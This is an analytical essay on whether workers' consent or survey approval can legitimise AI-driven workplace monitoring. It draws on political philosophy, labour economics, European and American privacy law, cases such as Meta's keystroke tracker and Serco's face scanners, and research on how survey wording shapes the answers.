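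A call handler who signs because she could not otherwise pay her rent resembles the woman in the desert. A colleague who signs because customers sometimes lie about what she told them, and she would like a record, resembles the woman behind the fence. The employer can fairly object that premise 3 is too strict, because the colleague's consent looks good even though she too would have lost her job by refusing. I think that objection is correct as far as it goes, but the two signatures are identical, so the firm cannot tell from them which woman signed for which reason. It could find out by removing the penalty for refusing and asking again.

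Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, holds that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. In *Republicanism* (1997) he says that one person dominates another when he can interfere in her choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to take her interests or opinions into account. The standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The slave may do as he likes all day, but only because the master lets him. Pettit observes that people in this position learn to flatter the powerful and keep out of their way.

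Suppose the firm drops the covering letter, and the call handler's manager tells her sincerely that nobody has to sign and that he would never hold a refusal against her. She still knows that he sets her shifts and writes her appraisal, and that his successor may be less easy-going. On Pettit's view, her manager's decency is not enough to make her free to refuse. She would be free if the firm had a rule that stopped any manager from penalising her for refusing, and somebody other than the manager enforced it.

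An employee can still consent to some of what her manager proposes. If he asks her to swap desks and she agrees, he may move her. The worry that she isn't free to refuse grows with what he could do to her if she did and how much he cares about her answer. A manager with a target for rolling out monitoring cares much more about her answer on that than about whether she will swap desks.

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues more broadly in *Private Government* (2017) that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, so firms have governments too. She calls a government private when the people under it have no standing to ask for reasons or take part in decisions, because their rulers can tell them it is none of their business. She thinks most American workplaces fit this description. To the objection that employees can quit, she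 replies that Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate.

Anderson's argument is more about legitimacy than coercion. A dictator's subject may sincerely agree with a decree that is still imposed on him. She lists four ways to protect people from those who govern them: the chance to leave, the rule of law, guaranteed rights, and a say in decisions. The firm's consent form gives the call handler only the chance to leave, which she already had.

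### What stops people refusing

Chowdhary and colleagues looked for these pressures by holding six online discussions of about 90 minutes each. In August 2022 they recruited 15 participants with different perspectives, such as managers, lawyers, software developers and union organisers, from ten organisations in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India. Rescheduling reduced one discussion to an interview with a single participant. The discussions were about Amellio, an app the researchers had invented, which would collect data through a work computer and a wearable sensor and give employees information about their own wellbeing. Nobody would have to use Amellio, but managers would encourage it.

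The researchers gave participants a definition of sexual consent from Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation. Under this definition, known as FRIES, consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. The participants then discussed what would get in the way of each condition at work.

Much of what they described involved no threat at all. One remedy the researchers proposed was a meeting in which an employee could raise concerns with her manager and one of Amellio's developers. A participant who had been a union organiser said that going to such a meeting would be like "outing yourself as someone with concerns". An autistic participant would not raise certain worries with a manager for fear of revealing the autism. Others spoke of not wanting to disappoint a manager, or of damaging the relationship. Several mentioned that Americans depend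 on their employers for health insurance, which makes it risky to hand an employer health data and also risky to lose the job. (The same fears can affect how candidly people answer a staff survey.)

One participant thought that inviting the whole workforce would be fine, and that an invitation would be coercive only if a manager singled out an individual. Another said it depended on how much she trusted and relied on the employer.

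The software also made it harder to refuse. Amellio's form asked people to accept all the data collection or none of it. Participants said that most services ask for permission once, at the start, and then make it hard to find the form again. Some who had built AI systems doubted that a tool like Amellio could work if each employee chose which data to withhold, so even a well-meaning employer might have trouble letting employees refuse only part of the collection.

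Some parts of FRIES are too demanding for the workplace. Planned Parenthood's "freely given" rules out any influence, but pay is an influence, and a call handler is entitled to accept scoring in return for two days a week at home. Participants doubted the need for enthusiasm, since people often accept something they dislike to get something they want, as patients do with root canals. Whether refusal carries a penalty is a better test than enthusiasm. To prevent penalties, participants suggested that staff should have to opt in, the employer should guarantee that no one will be penalized for refusing, and managers should not know who signed up.

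A study of fifteen people cannot show how common these obstacles are. All the participants were white or Asian and highly educated, with expertise in software, privacy or AI, and most worked in technology. None of them was choosing whether to use a real product. The researchers introduced FRIES before asking about obstacles, so participants unsurprisingly found obstacles to each part of it. The study is more useful as a list of things that can make refusing hard. Call handlers and warehouse pickers, who are easier to replace than AI specialists, probably face more of these obstacles, but the study did not include workers like them.

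### The case for respecting the signature

Defenders of freedom of contract think these arguments insult the call handler, an adult who weighed a monitored job against her other options and chose it. People trade comfort, safety and free time for money whenever they accept work, and on this view they can trade privacy too. Some people do not mind software logging their keystrokes and would gladly accept it for an extra £1,500 a year. Declaring their consent void is paternalist, because it stops them selling something they are willing to sell and replaces their judgement of what their privacy is worth with somebody else's.

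They also think that competition stops employers from abusing their power. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that the existence of other employers protects an employee from coercion by her own. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz went further in 1972 and denied that a firm has any special authority over its staff. On their view, an employer who tells a typist which letter to type is like a customer who tells a grocer which tuna to supply, because the only penalty either can impose is to stop doing business. The legal scholar Richard Epstein defended the at-will contract in 1984 partly because it lets a worker quit as suddenly as the firm can dismiss her, and because a firm that abuses its power will lose good workers and its reputation. In a reply published in Anderson's own book, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that firms compete for staff by treating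 them well, and that workplaces are freer than she claims.

Nozick supplied the philosophical part of this case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that a worker who must choose between an unpleasant job and starvation still chooses voluntarily, so long as everybody who narrowed her options acted within their rights. G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, answered that by this reasoning a justly convicted prisoner is not forced to stay in prison. Cohen's example is a good reason not to define "forced" in terms of rights, but it does not settle whether the employer did anything wrong, which matters most to defenders of at-will employment.

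The charge of paternalism works well against a rule that forbids employees from agreeing to monitoring. It is much weaker against a rule that forbids penalising those who refuse, because anyone who wants the software can still have it. A firm could also pay volunteers extra, which would let employees sell their privacy if they wished. A defender might answer that a big enough bonus for volunteers is a penalty for everyone else. That depends on the baseline, meaning whether refusers keep the pay they already had. The covering letter offers the call handler no bonus, so all she gets for giving up some privacy is the job she already had.

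### What leaving costs

The argument from competition works only if employees can leave without losing much and employers suffer when they do. Some workers can leave that easily. Robert Topel and Michael Ward found in 1992 that young American men typically held seven jobs in their first ten years of work, and that gains from changing jobs made up at least a third of their wage growth. A 23-year-old call handler, for example, may lose little by quitting.

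Long-serving employees can lose much more. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-tenured Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms in the early 1980s. The workers' long-run earnings losses averaged about 25% a year. Pennsylvania's economy was weak at the time, so a typical employee might lose less in a healthy labour market. But an employee who lost her job for refusing monitoring would also be looking for work at a time she did not choose.

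Employees may also misjudge what they could earn elsewhere. Simon Jäger and colleagues (2024), in *Worker Beliefs about Outside Options*, found that German workers tended to assume other employers would pay about what they already earned. Those who could expect to earn 10% more elsewhere anticipated a rise of only about 1%. Such workers are freer to refuse than they think, but they will decide based on the pay they expect elsewhere.

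To measure how much a pay cut hurts an employer, economists estimate how many workers it loses. In a perfectly competitive market, a firm that paid 1% less than its rivals would lose all its workers. Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein estimated in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (2022) that a worker at the average American manufacturing plant receives about 65 cents of each extra dollar her work brings in. In the standard model, that share equals *e*/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the percentage by which a firm's workforce eventually shrinks when pay falls by 1%. A share of 0.65 implies that a 1% pay cut would eventually shrink the workforce by about 1.9%.

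Suppose that all 1,000 people at the hypothetical firm dislike monitoring as much as they would dislike a 5% pay cut. With *e* at 1.9, the firm would eventually have about 9% fewer staff, a drop of roughly 90 people. That would make some employers reconsider. But about 910 people who dislike monitoring just as much would remain. Their staying shows only that the job with monitoring is better than their next best option, not that they could have refused monitoring on acceptable terms.

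The size of this elasticity is uncertain. Anna Sokolova and Todd Sorensen's 2021 review of 1,320 estimates from 53 studies found that the estimates varied greatly with the method and showed signs of selective reporting. The studies also concern pay, so applying their findings to monitoring is an inference. Still, low mobility appears even where changing employers takes a few clicks. In 2020, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues estimated the elasticity at about 0.1 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for many different clients. At that elasticity, a client could cut pay by 10% and lose only about 1% of the work.

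### Meta's keystroke programme

In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional snapshots of their screens. The stated purpose of this Model Capability Initiative was to train AI agents to use computers as people do. It was not quite an AI oversight system, since it was not meant to score or direct anyone, but it monitored staff as closely as one would. Meta said that it would not use the data in performance reviews, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

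When an employee asked how to opt out, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Meta had announced the measure without asking employees to agree, so there was no consent to assess. Employees who objected could quit, and Meta's highly paid engineers are better placed than most workers to do so, which makes them a favourable case for the argument from competition. But that same week, according to Platformer, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled.

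Staff protested instead. In May, flyers appeared in meeting rooms, by vending machines and in toilets at several American offices, denouncing the tracking software as an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and urging people to sign a petition against it (The Next Web, 2026). The flyers cited the National Labor Relations Act, which protects American workers who organise to improve their conditions. More than 1,500 employees signed the petition, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*.

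Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026), citing a report of an internal memo, said that Meta had made concessions on 2 June. Employees could now pause the tracker for 30 minutes, some could request exemptions, and Meta would strengthen privacy protections. The petitioners still demanded that Meta scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever". The concessions partly support Epstein and Cowen, since employees won them from one of the largest companies in the world within about six weeks, without a new law. But employees won them by organising, and the reports give no sign that resignations led to them. Meta also still decided who could refuse, since employees had to ask it for an exemption, and this is the kind of dependence Pettit describes.

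Meta suspended its mouse-tracking programme on 22 June. Stan (2026), in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, reported that the company had left sensitive data exposed. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), an engineer had discovered that people across Meta could read what the tracker collected, including private conversations. By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, equal to a little over 2% of Meta's workforce of about 80,000. The programme covered only staff in the United States, so the signatures represented a larger share of affected employees.

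As of mid-September 2026, Meta had neither resumed nor cancelled the suspended programme. The company indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. Meta had not explained how it used the data it had already collected, or whether it had trained any models on them, so employees had no way to check the assurance they received in April.

Some employees already suspected Meta of using data on their activity against them. In July, 26 of the people selected for redundancy sued, claiming that Meta had used keystroke and activity-monitoring data, along with other measures, to decide whom to lay off, and that this counted against people who had taken medical or family leave (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*). Meta said that the claims had no merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions. As Ortutay and Olson describe it, the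 complaint does not name the April programme, and the allegation does not show that Meta broke its promise about that programme.

The case also shows some of what even well-paid employees lose with a job. The plaintiffs listed health insurance, protected leave, shares they had not yet received and, for some, the right to stay in the country. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, a law firm's summary, explains that the judge declined to block the layoffs for the time being because money could later make up for most of these losses, though he thought immigration status was different. Four plaintiffs held visas that Meta sponsored, and after losing their jobs they would have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the United States.

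If Meta brings the programme back as an option, an engineer on one of those visas will have to decide whether to turn down something Meta's leadership wants, soon after the company cut a tenth of its staff. Meta could make it easier to say no by guaranteeing that no one will be penalised for it and by keeping the sign-up list hidden from managers, both of which were suggested in the Amellio discussions.

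## How the law treats an employee's consent

A European data protection regulator would almost certainly reject the call handler's consent because she signed under threat of dismissal. In most of the United States, the firm could rely on her signature, and could often have started monitoring her without it. In both systems, an employer's legal right to monitor staff usually does not depend on whether they approve.

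### The European definition

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers almost anything an employer does with information about identifiable employees, including logging their activity and scoring their calls. The employer needs one of six legal grounds to do this, including consent. The others that matter most at work apply when the employer needs the data to carry out a contract with the employee, to meet a legal obligation, or to pursue its own "legitimate interests" that the employee's interests do not outweigh.

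Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication", by a statement or a clear affirmative action, that a person agrees to the use of data about her. In the argument from survey to legitimacy, indicating agreement corresponds to premise 2, giving it freely to premise 3, and the words "specific" and "informed" to premise 4. Premise 5, which extends the consent to colleagues who said no or said nothing, has no equivalent in the definition, because one employee cannot consent to the use of data about another.

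Article 7 also requires the employer to be able to prove that the employee consented. A request for consent inside a longer document must be clearly distinguishable from the rest. The employer must tell her beforehand that she can withdraw, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Anyone judging whether she consented freely must take "utmost account" of whether the employer made a contract conditional on her consent to processing of personal data that the contract did not require. The firm's covering letter made the call handler's job conditional on call scoring, which the firm had done without throughout her eleven years there.

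The GDPR also has recitals, which explain its purposes and guide interpretation but are not binding. Under Recital 43, consent should not count where there is a "clear imbalance" between the person and the organisation that wants the data. Consent is also presumed not to be free if a person had to accept several uses of her data together when it would have made sense to let her choose among them. Amellio, the invented wellbeing app with the all-or-nothing form, would be vulnerable on that ground.

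### How regulators read "freely given"

Recital 43 gives public authorities as its example of the stronger party and does not mention employers. Regulators extended the point to employers. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators, concluded in *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017) that consent is "highly unlikely" to be a legal ground for using employees' data unless they can refuse without adverse consequences. The European Data Protection Board replaced the Working Party in 2018. Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) repeated the opinion's central sentence almost word for word, which says that for most uses of data at work, the legal ground "cannot and should not" be the employees' consent.

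The European Data Protection Board and the Article 29 Working Party both base their reasoning on the employee's dependence on her employer. The Board says an employee is unlikely to be able to refuse a request, such as one to switch on cameras, without "fear or real risk" of suffering for it. Since fear is enough, a regulator doesn't have to find that the employer threatened anybody. Consent therefore fails the legal test much more easily than Wertheimer's, which required a wrongful proposal. The legal test is closer to Pettit's view that a kind manager does not make an employee free to refuse. The Working Party also ruled out consent by inaction, so an employee does not consent to tracking by leaving on a feature that was already enabled when she got her laptop.

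There is a reasonable case that the regulators went too far. The European Commission's first draft of the GDPR, in 2012, named employment as an example of a relationship too unequal for consent, but lawmakers removed the example. Recital 155 of the final text instead allows member states to set conditions for relying on employees' consent, and those conditions would be pointless if such consent were never valid. Austrian law requires each employee's consent to some kinds of monitoring in firms without a works council. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that Facebook's market dominance did not by itself prevent its users from consenting freely, though it was an important factor. Regulators' guidelines do not bind that court. The safest reading is that an employer may try to rely on consent but has to show why its own staff were free to refuse.

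### When refusing costs nothing

The European Data Protection Board gives an example in which employees can consent freely. A film crew plans to shoot in part of an office, and the employer asks whether the people who sit there agree to appear in the background. Those who refuse are not penalized and get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building during filming. The Board's other examples also depend on refusal carrying no penalty. For instance, a public school can ask students for consent to print their photographs in a magazine if refusing does not affect their education.

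An employee in that office may still worry about looking awkward in front of the boss, so the Board can't really be requiring the absence of all fear. Consent can be valid in the film crew example because little is at stake, the employer gets its film either way, and anyone who refuses gets an equally good place to work. Call scoring could in principle meet the same conditions if the firm let handlers choose assessment by a supervisor who listens to a few calls, and treated both groups alike in decisions on pay and promotion. But few employers who buy software to score every call want to keep the old method too.

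German law gives employers more room to rely on consent. Under Section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act, any assessment of an employee's consent must consider how dependent she is on the employer and the circumstances in which she agreed. Her consent may be free in particular if it brings her a legal or economic advantage, or if she and the employer share the same interests. According to JD Supra's *Germany Enacts GDPR Implementation Law*, the legislative materials mention private use of the company's IT systems and the introduction of occupational health management as examples.

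The first of those examples is easy to defend. An employee who refuses the monitoring that comes with private use still has a computer for her work. She has only passed up a perk, which leaves her where she would have been without the proposal. It would be different if staff had been allowed to use their laptops privately for years and the employer now withdrew that permission from anyone who refused monitoring. The text of section 26(2) does not distinguish these two cases, but the European Data Protection Board presumably would, since it wants refusal to have "no adverse consequences at all".

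Shared interests are a weaker test. Nearly every vendor of monitoring software can describe one, such as preventing burnout, and an employee may share the goal but dislike the method. The people who discussed Amellio, which was meant to help employees look after their own wellbeing, thought of many reasons a colleague would be afraid to turn it down.

German courts had accepted employee consent even before the GDPR. National Law Review's *Employee Consent to Use Personal Data Reliable Under German Law* describes two Federal Labour Court decisions, from 2014 and 2015, about employees whose images appeared in their employer's marketing. The court held that employees can consent voluntarily, but that an employee who wants to revoke consent must consider the employer's interests. That condition is hard to reconcile with Article 7 of the GDPR, which lets a person withdraw consent at any time and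 does not require a reason.

### PwC asks for consent it does not need

PwC's business services company in Greece required employees to consent to the use of their personal data. The Hellenic DPA (2019), the Greek data protection authority, investigated after a complaint and found that the company used the data to carry out employment contracts, meet legal obligations and run the business. The company had other legal grounds for these uses and did not need consent. The authority also thought employees could not freely give it.

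The Hellenic DPA thought it was unfair of PwC to ask employees for consent, because this gave them the false impression that the processing depended on their agreement, while the company was really relying on grounds it had never told them about. An employer that asks for consent has to be ready to act on a refusal, and PwC was not. If an employee had withdrawn her consent, PwC would have had to stop using her data, yet it could hardly employ her without records of her pay and tax.

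PwC also had employees sign a statement that the data it held on them was relevant and appropriate to their employment. Proving this was the company's duty, and the Hellenic DPA objected that PwC had passed that duty to its staff. The regulator fined PwC €150,000, less than 0.4% of its annual turnover of about €42 million, and gave it three months to correct its practices.

The Greek authority's reasoning is stricter than the GDPR in treating consent as a last resort, available only when no other ground applies, whereas the GDPR lists its six grounds without ranking them. But the complaint about the false impression does not depend on consent being a last resort. It would apply equally to an employer who tells staff that a monitoring system "has your consent" but intends to run it whatever they answer.

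### Serco Leisure and the face scanners

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In February 2024 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2024), ordered Serco Leisure and several trusts to stop scanning employees' faces and fingerprints to record when they clocked in and out. Serco runs leisure centres for trusts and local authorities. The scanners covered at least 2,283 people at 38 sites, and Serco estimated that they had carried out about seven million scans.

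The ICO's *Enforcement Notice* (2024) explains that Serco relied on its employment contracts and legitimate interests, rather than on its staff's consent. Serco said that a minority of staff had abused sign-in sheets and that people at one site had shared swipe cards, but it gave no figures. It argued that only biometrics could stop employees clocking in for one another. The ICO replied that Serco could have used cards, fobs or sheets and disciplined anyone who cheated. Scanning everyone's face was therefore not necessary, and both of Serco's legal grounds require necessity.

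Serco gave employees very little choice. Its operating procedure warned that refusing to enrol could lead to an investigation and disciplinary action, and its first written assessment called an opt-out "unsuitable". In 2021, more than a year into the ICO's investigation, Serco amended the assessment so that it would consider an alternative for anyone who raised concerns. When one employee did complain, Serco offered a meeting with the company that supplied the scanners and said that the employee would have to use the system on returning to work. Serco had only ever provided an alternative when a scanner failed to recognise somebody's face. In the ICO's view, better information would not have been enough, because the imbalance of power meant that even employees who knew they could object might not have felt able to.

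Serco and the ICO each received one complaint about the scanners. If going along with a system counted as consent, Serco could have claimed the agreement of more than 99.9% of its staff. The ICO investigated only because one of its employees happened to notice a scanner at one of the centres in 2019. After the order, a spokesman told the press that Serco had engaged with its staff in advance and that the technology was "well-received by colleagues" (Saker-Clark, 2024, *Serco Leisure ordered to stop using facial recognition tech on workers*). That may well be true, since many people would rather look at a camera than hunt for a card. But the legal question was whether Serco needed the scans to pay its staff correctly, and whether staff liked them had no bearing on that.

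### The grounds that employers use instead

Because employees' consent is so unreliable, the Article 29 Working Party told employers to rely on other legal grounds. Necessity for a contract covers processing such as using bank details to pay wages, and legal obligation covers tax records. Most monitoring has to rest on legitimate interests, which requires a legitimate purpose, technology that is necessary and proportionate to that purpose, and the least intrusive method available. The employer also has to limit the monitoring, for example by keeping it out of break rooms and personal files, or by sampling instead of watching continuously. The hypothetical firm would have to explain why it scores every call when a sample might be enough.

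An employee who cannot refuse still has some protection under this ground. The employer must tell her about the monitoring. She can object to it because of her particular situation, and the employer must then stop using her data unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh hers. If the employer relied on consent instead, she could withdraw it without giving a reason, and the employer could not contest her decision. A few practices are unlawful whatever the ground. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions.

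An employer that relies on legitimate interests bases its right to run the system on a judgement that its needs outweigh the intrusion. That right doesn't depend on whether employees say in surveys that they accept the system. There is nothing shameful in this, since people also pay taxes and pass through airport security without consenting in any strong sense. But the employer can't then say that the system is legitimate because the staff agreed to it, since its own privacy notice gives a different reason.

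Meeting these conditions also does not make a system fair to work under. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that an employer can comply with data protection rules and still set unreasonable targets, schedule shifts unfairly or put workers under too much pressure. The rules mainly concern what the employer does with data, but the call handler may care more about the quota.

Workers also need information to enforce their legal protections, because the employer holds the evidence. Six Uber drivers used the GDPR's right of access to seek the data and logic behind their ratings, prices and trips, and in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to disclose some of it. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that was before the European Parliament in November 2026, could make such requests easier to refuse. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study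 for the European Trade Union Institute by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who applied the amendments in hindsight to four successful cases. They concluded that an employer could turn down a worker who wanted the data as evidence for an employment dispute. The institute is the research body of the European trade union movement and has a side in this debate, but its concern is reasonable. If the law lets employers monitor workers without asking, workers depend even more on being able to check what their employers do.

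### Notice and a signature in the United States

No general federal law in the United States requires private employers to have a legal basis for using employee data. Monitoring is lawful unless a specific rule forbids it. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of calls and emails, but Adem, Mitchell and Pontious explain in *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring* that the Act's exceptions let employers monitor communications on their own systems and in the ordinary course of business. The Act also allows interception if one party to the communication has consented.

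Beyond the statutes, courts mostly ask whether the employee reasonably expected privacy and whether the employer's intrusion was reasonable. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed a city to read messages on a pager it had issued to a police officer, because the city had a work-related reason and kept the search limited. The city had also warned staff that it might read their messages. The Constitution's limits on searches do not apply to private employers, so their employees depend on state law.

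Employers therefore have a strong incentive to tell staff to expect no privacy, and to get a signature. SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, publishes a template for this, with one signature line and no option to decline. By signing, the employee acknowledges that the company monitors its workplace, agrees to its policies and gives her consent. The template also tells her to expect no privacy except in areas such as restrooms and showers. It leaves the description of particular monitoring systems to the orientation materials.

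The form would fail almost all of the GDPR's requirements for consent. It merges consent with an acknowledgement and offers no way to withdraw. In an American court it is useful mainly as proof of notice, since an employee who has signed a statement that she should expect no privacy will struggle to argue that she expected it. New York's law uses more accurate terms. Since 2022 it has required private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring and obtain an acknowledgement, without calling that consent.

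Illinois does require consent for face and fingerprint scans, under a 2008 statute that has cost employers a great deal in court. But the "written release" that the statute requires can be one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment". A British regulator objected to Serco's scanning scheme partly because employees had so little choice, but an Illinois leisure centre could make its staff accept the same scanners or lose their jobs, so long as it first told them in writing what it was collecting, why and for how long.

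American courts sometimes refuse to find consent in a policy. Shortly before suing her employer, a New Jersey home care company, Marina Stengart used her work laptop to write to her lawyer through a private, password-protected email account. The company recovered the messages from the laptop and read them. Its policy claimed the right to review everything on its systems, but also permitted occasional personal use and did not mention private web accounts. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), the state's Supreme Court held that she could reasonably expect those emails to stay private. Adem and colleagues read the decision as declining to find meaningful consent in a vague policy or to treat the company's ownership of the laptop as decisive.

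The ruling is narrow because an employer can fix a vague policy by writing a clearer one, which needs no one's agreement. The court did say that even a clear policy could not entitle an employer to read an employee's emails to her lawyer in such an account, but that was because the law gives special protection to legal advice. Call scoring and activity logs have no similar protection. The California Supreme Court set a different kind of limit in *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), accepting that surveillance can violate employees' privacy if it is intrusive enough, even when the employer has a good reason. It still ruled for the employer, which had hidden a camera in an office to catch someone misusing a computer at night.

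### What the firm's survey could do

Suppose the firm of 1,000 is in Europe and offers its survey as proof of consent. Because the answers are anonymous, the firm can neither prove that a particular person consented nor let anyone withdraw consent, and Article 7 requires both. Serco's experience suggests that the survey cannot show necessity either.

A staff survey does have a place in European law. Before using data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, an employer must carry out an impact assessment and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people affected or their representatives. A survey is one way to do that. If it showed that people minded activity logging much more than call scoring, the firm could drop the logger or explain why it was keeping it. Strong and informed support might also count a little in the firm's favour when it weighs its interests against those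 of its staff. The 180 who object still keep their own right to object, however many of their colleagues are in favour. An employer that went ahead despite a bad result would also have to explain why to a regulator.

In the United States the same survey would matter less. It could not replace written notice in states that require it. At best, it could help the firm show that staff knew about the software or, if an employee sued over privacy, that most of her colleagues did not find it offensive. A firm that had given clear notice would rarely need this evidence. Even if 700 of the 1,000 had called the software unacceptable, the firm could still switch it on immediately in most states.

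## How wording, sponsors and information shape the answers

A firm that wants to cite its staff survey in an impact assessment, or to show a judge that most people do not mind its software, needs the answers to be accurate. The argument from survey to legitimacy assumes that they are (premise 1) and that workers knew what they were agreeing to (premise 4). Survey researchers can test both premises by varying the question, or what people know before they answer, and measuring how much the answers change.

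### One technology, several purposes

In December 2022, 11,004 American adults told pollsters whether they favoured or opposed various ways for employers to use AI and facial recognition. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2023) gives the exact wording and the results.

| Use by employers | Favour | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI to monitor driving on company trips | 43% | 34% | 23% |
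| AI to analyse how retail workers interact with customers | 34% | 37% | 28% |
| AI to evaluate how well people do their jobs | 31% | 39% | 29% |
| AI to record exactly what people do on work computers | 27% | 51% | 22% |
| AI to keep track of when office workers are at their desks | 20% | 56% | 24% |
| AI to track workers' movements | 15% | 61% | 23% |
| Facial recognition to track attendance | 45% | 35% | 20% |
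| Facial recognition to track how often workers take breaks | 25% | 52% | 22% |
| Facial recognition to analyse facial expressions | 9% | 70% | 20% |

The same people answered all these questions in the same week and on the same scale, so the differences come from what the employer would be doing. Support for facial recognition fell from 45% to 9% as the purpose changed, although a firm could use the same cameras for all three purposes. If staff supported the cameras to record attendance and the firm later used them to count breaks, the earlier support would be weak evidence that staff accepted the new use.

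Monitoring driving was nearly three times as popular as tracking movements, even though a firm that monitors a van driver's trips is also tracking her movements. Safety probably explains much of the gap. Most respondents share the road with company vans but do not drive one for a living, so they would benefit from the monitoring without being monitored themselves.

In Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, 68% of full-time workers opposed tracking workers' movements, compared with 60% of part-time workers and 54% of people who were not working. A figure for all adults therefore understates opposition among the people such a system would track.

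The hypothetical firm of 1,000 asked staff whether they found "the system" acceptable, but the system both logs activity and scores calls. The closest equivalents in the Pew survey drew 27% and 34% support. The firm's question also left out how managers would use the scores. In the same survey, 22% favoured using AI-collected information to decide who gets a promotion and 14% favoured using it to decide who loses their job. A call handler could accept scoring as a training aid but reject it as grounds for dismissal, and could not express both views with a single tick.

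### What the sponsor asks

Zety, which offers CV-writing tools, surveyed 1,000 Americans in February 2025. Zety's *62% of Employees Oppose Musk-Style Monitoring* reports that 36% thought employers had the right to monitor computer use, emails and online activity during working hours to keep employees on task. 21% opposed this as a violation of privacy, and 43% thought it should depend on the role and industry.

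In the Zety poll 21% opposed monitoring, while 51% opposed the recording of work computers in the Pew survey, but the two questions differed in several ways. Pew asked about AI that records "exactly what people are doing". Zety's answer options did not mention AI, and they mentioned the benefit that employees would stay on task. Pew asked whether people favoured the practice, while Zety asked whether employers had a right to it, and someone can accept that right but still not want employers to use it. Zety also offered "it depends", which probably attracted people who would otherwise have said no. Like Zety's answer options, the Qualtrics question on passive listening mentioned a benefit and no drawback.

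Zety's headline figure of 62% came from a question about Elon Musk's demand that American federal employees send in a list of five accomplishments every week, which requires no monitoring software. From the question that was about monitoring, a software vendor could accurately have announced that 79% of workers accept it in at least some jobs, by adding the 36% to the 43%, and a privacy campaigner could just as accurately have announced that 64% reject a general right to monitor, by adding the 43% to the 21%. Only 4% of the same respondents picked tracking or surveillance software as the best way to measure performance.

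Sponsors tend to publish findings that suit their business. Qualtrics sells software for listening to employees and found that employees were open to it. Zety serves job seekers and found that 30% of workers would start looking for another job if their employer copied Musk's policy. ExpressVPN sells privacy software, and its *U.S. survey* led with the finding that one in six workers would quit over workplace surveillance. Sponsors can do this without falsifying anything, because they choose which questions to ask and which answer to put in the headline. Readers can allow for this by checking the full questionnaire, which Pew Research Center publishes and many companies do not.

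### Experiments on wording

Comparing polls cannot show how much of the difference in their results comes from the wording, since the samples and dates differ too. Researchers solve this by randomly splitting one sample and giving each half a different version of the question. Any large gap between the halves must then come from the wording.

In a question-wording experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked half of his sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy and the other half whether it should forbid them, CBS News recounts. While 21% would allow the speeches, 39% would not forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the same pattern in the mid-1970s, according to Brookings. In three experiments, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, and about half as many would "forbid" it.

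*Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) pooled all studies of this asymmetry since 1940. The effect held across questions and experiments and was large on average, though its size varied widely. Hans-J. Hippler and Norbert Schwarz suggested in *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* that it comes from indifferent people, who answer "no" to both versions because they don't want to forbid the thing or endorse it. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* attributes the effect to the answer options instead. People hold much the same attitude whichever question they get, but translate it differently into a yes or a no.

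An employer could exploit this without lying. If the firm asked whether scoring calls should be forbidden, employees who did not much care would say no, and management could report that most staff opposed a ban. But an employee who would not forbid call scoring might still refuse to let the firm score her own calls.

The name of a system can also matter. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran an experiment with a story that closely resembles the situation at the hypothetical firm. In the story, a manager or one of six kinds of software evaluates Chris, a customer service worker, by analysing the content and tone of his calls. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the evaluation was to Chris and how much they trusted it.

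| Evaluator of Chris's calls | Fairness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 |

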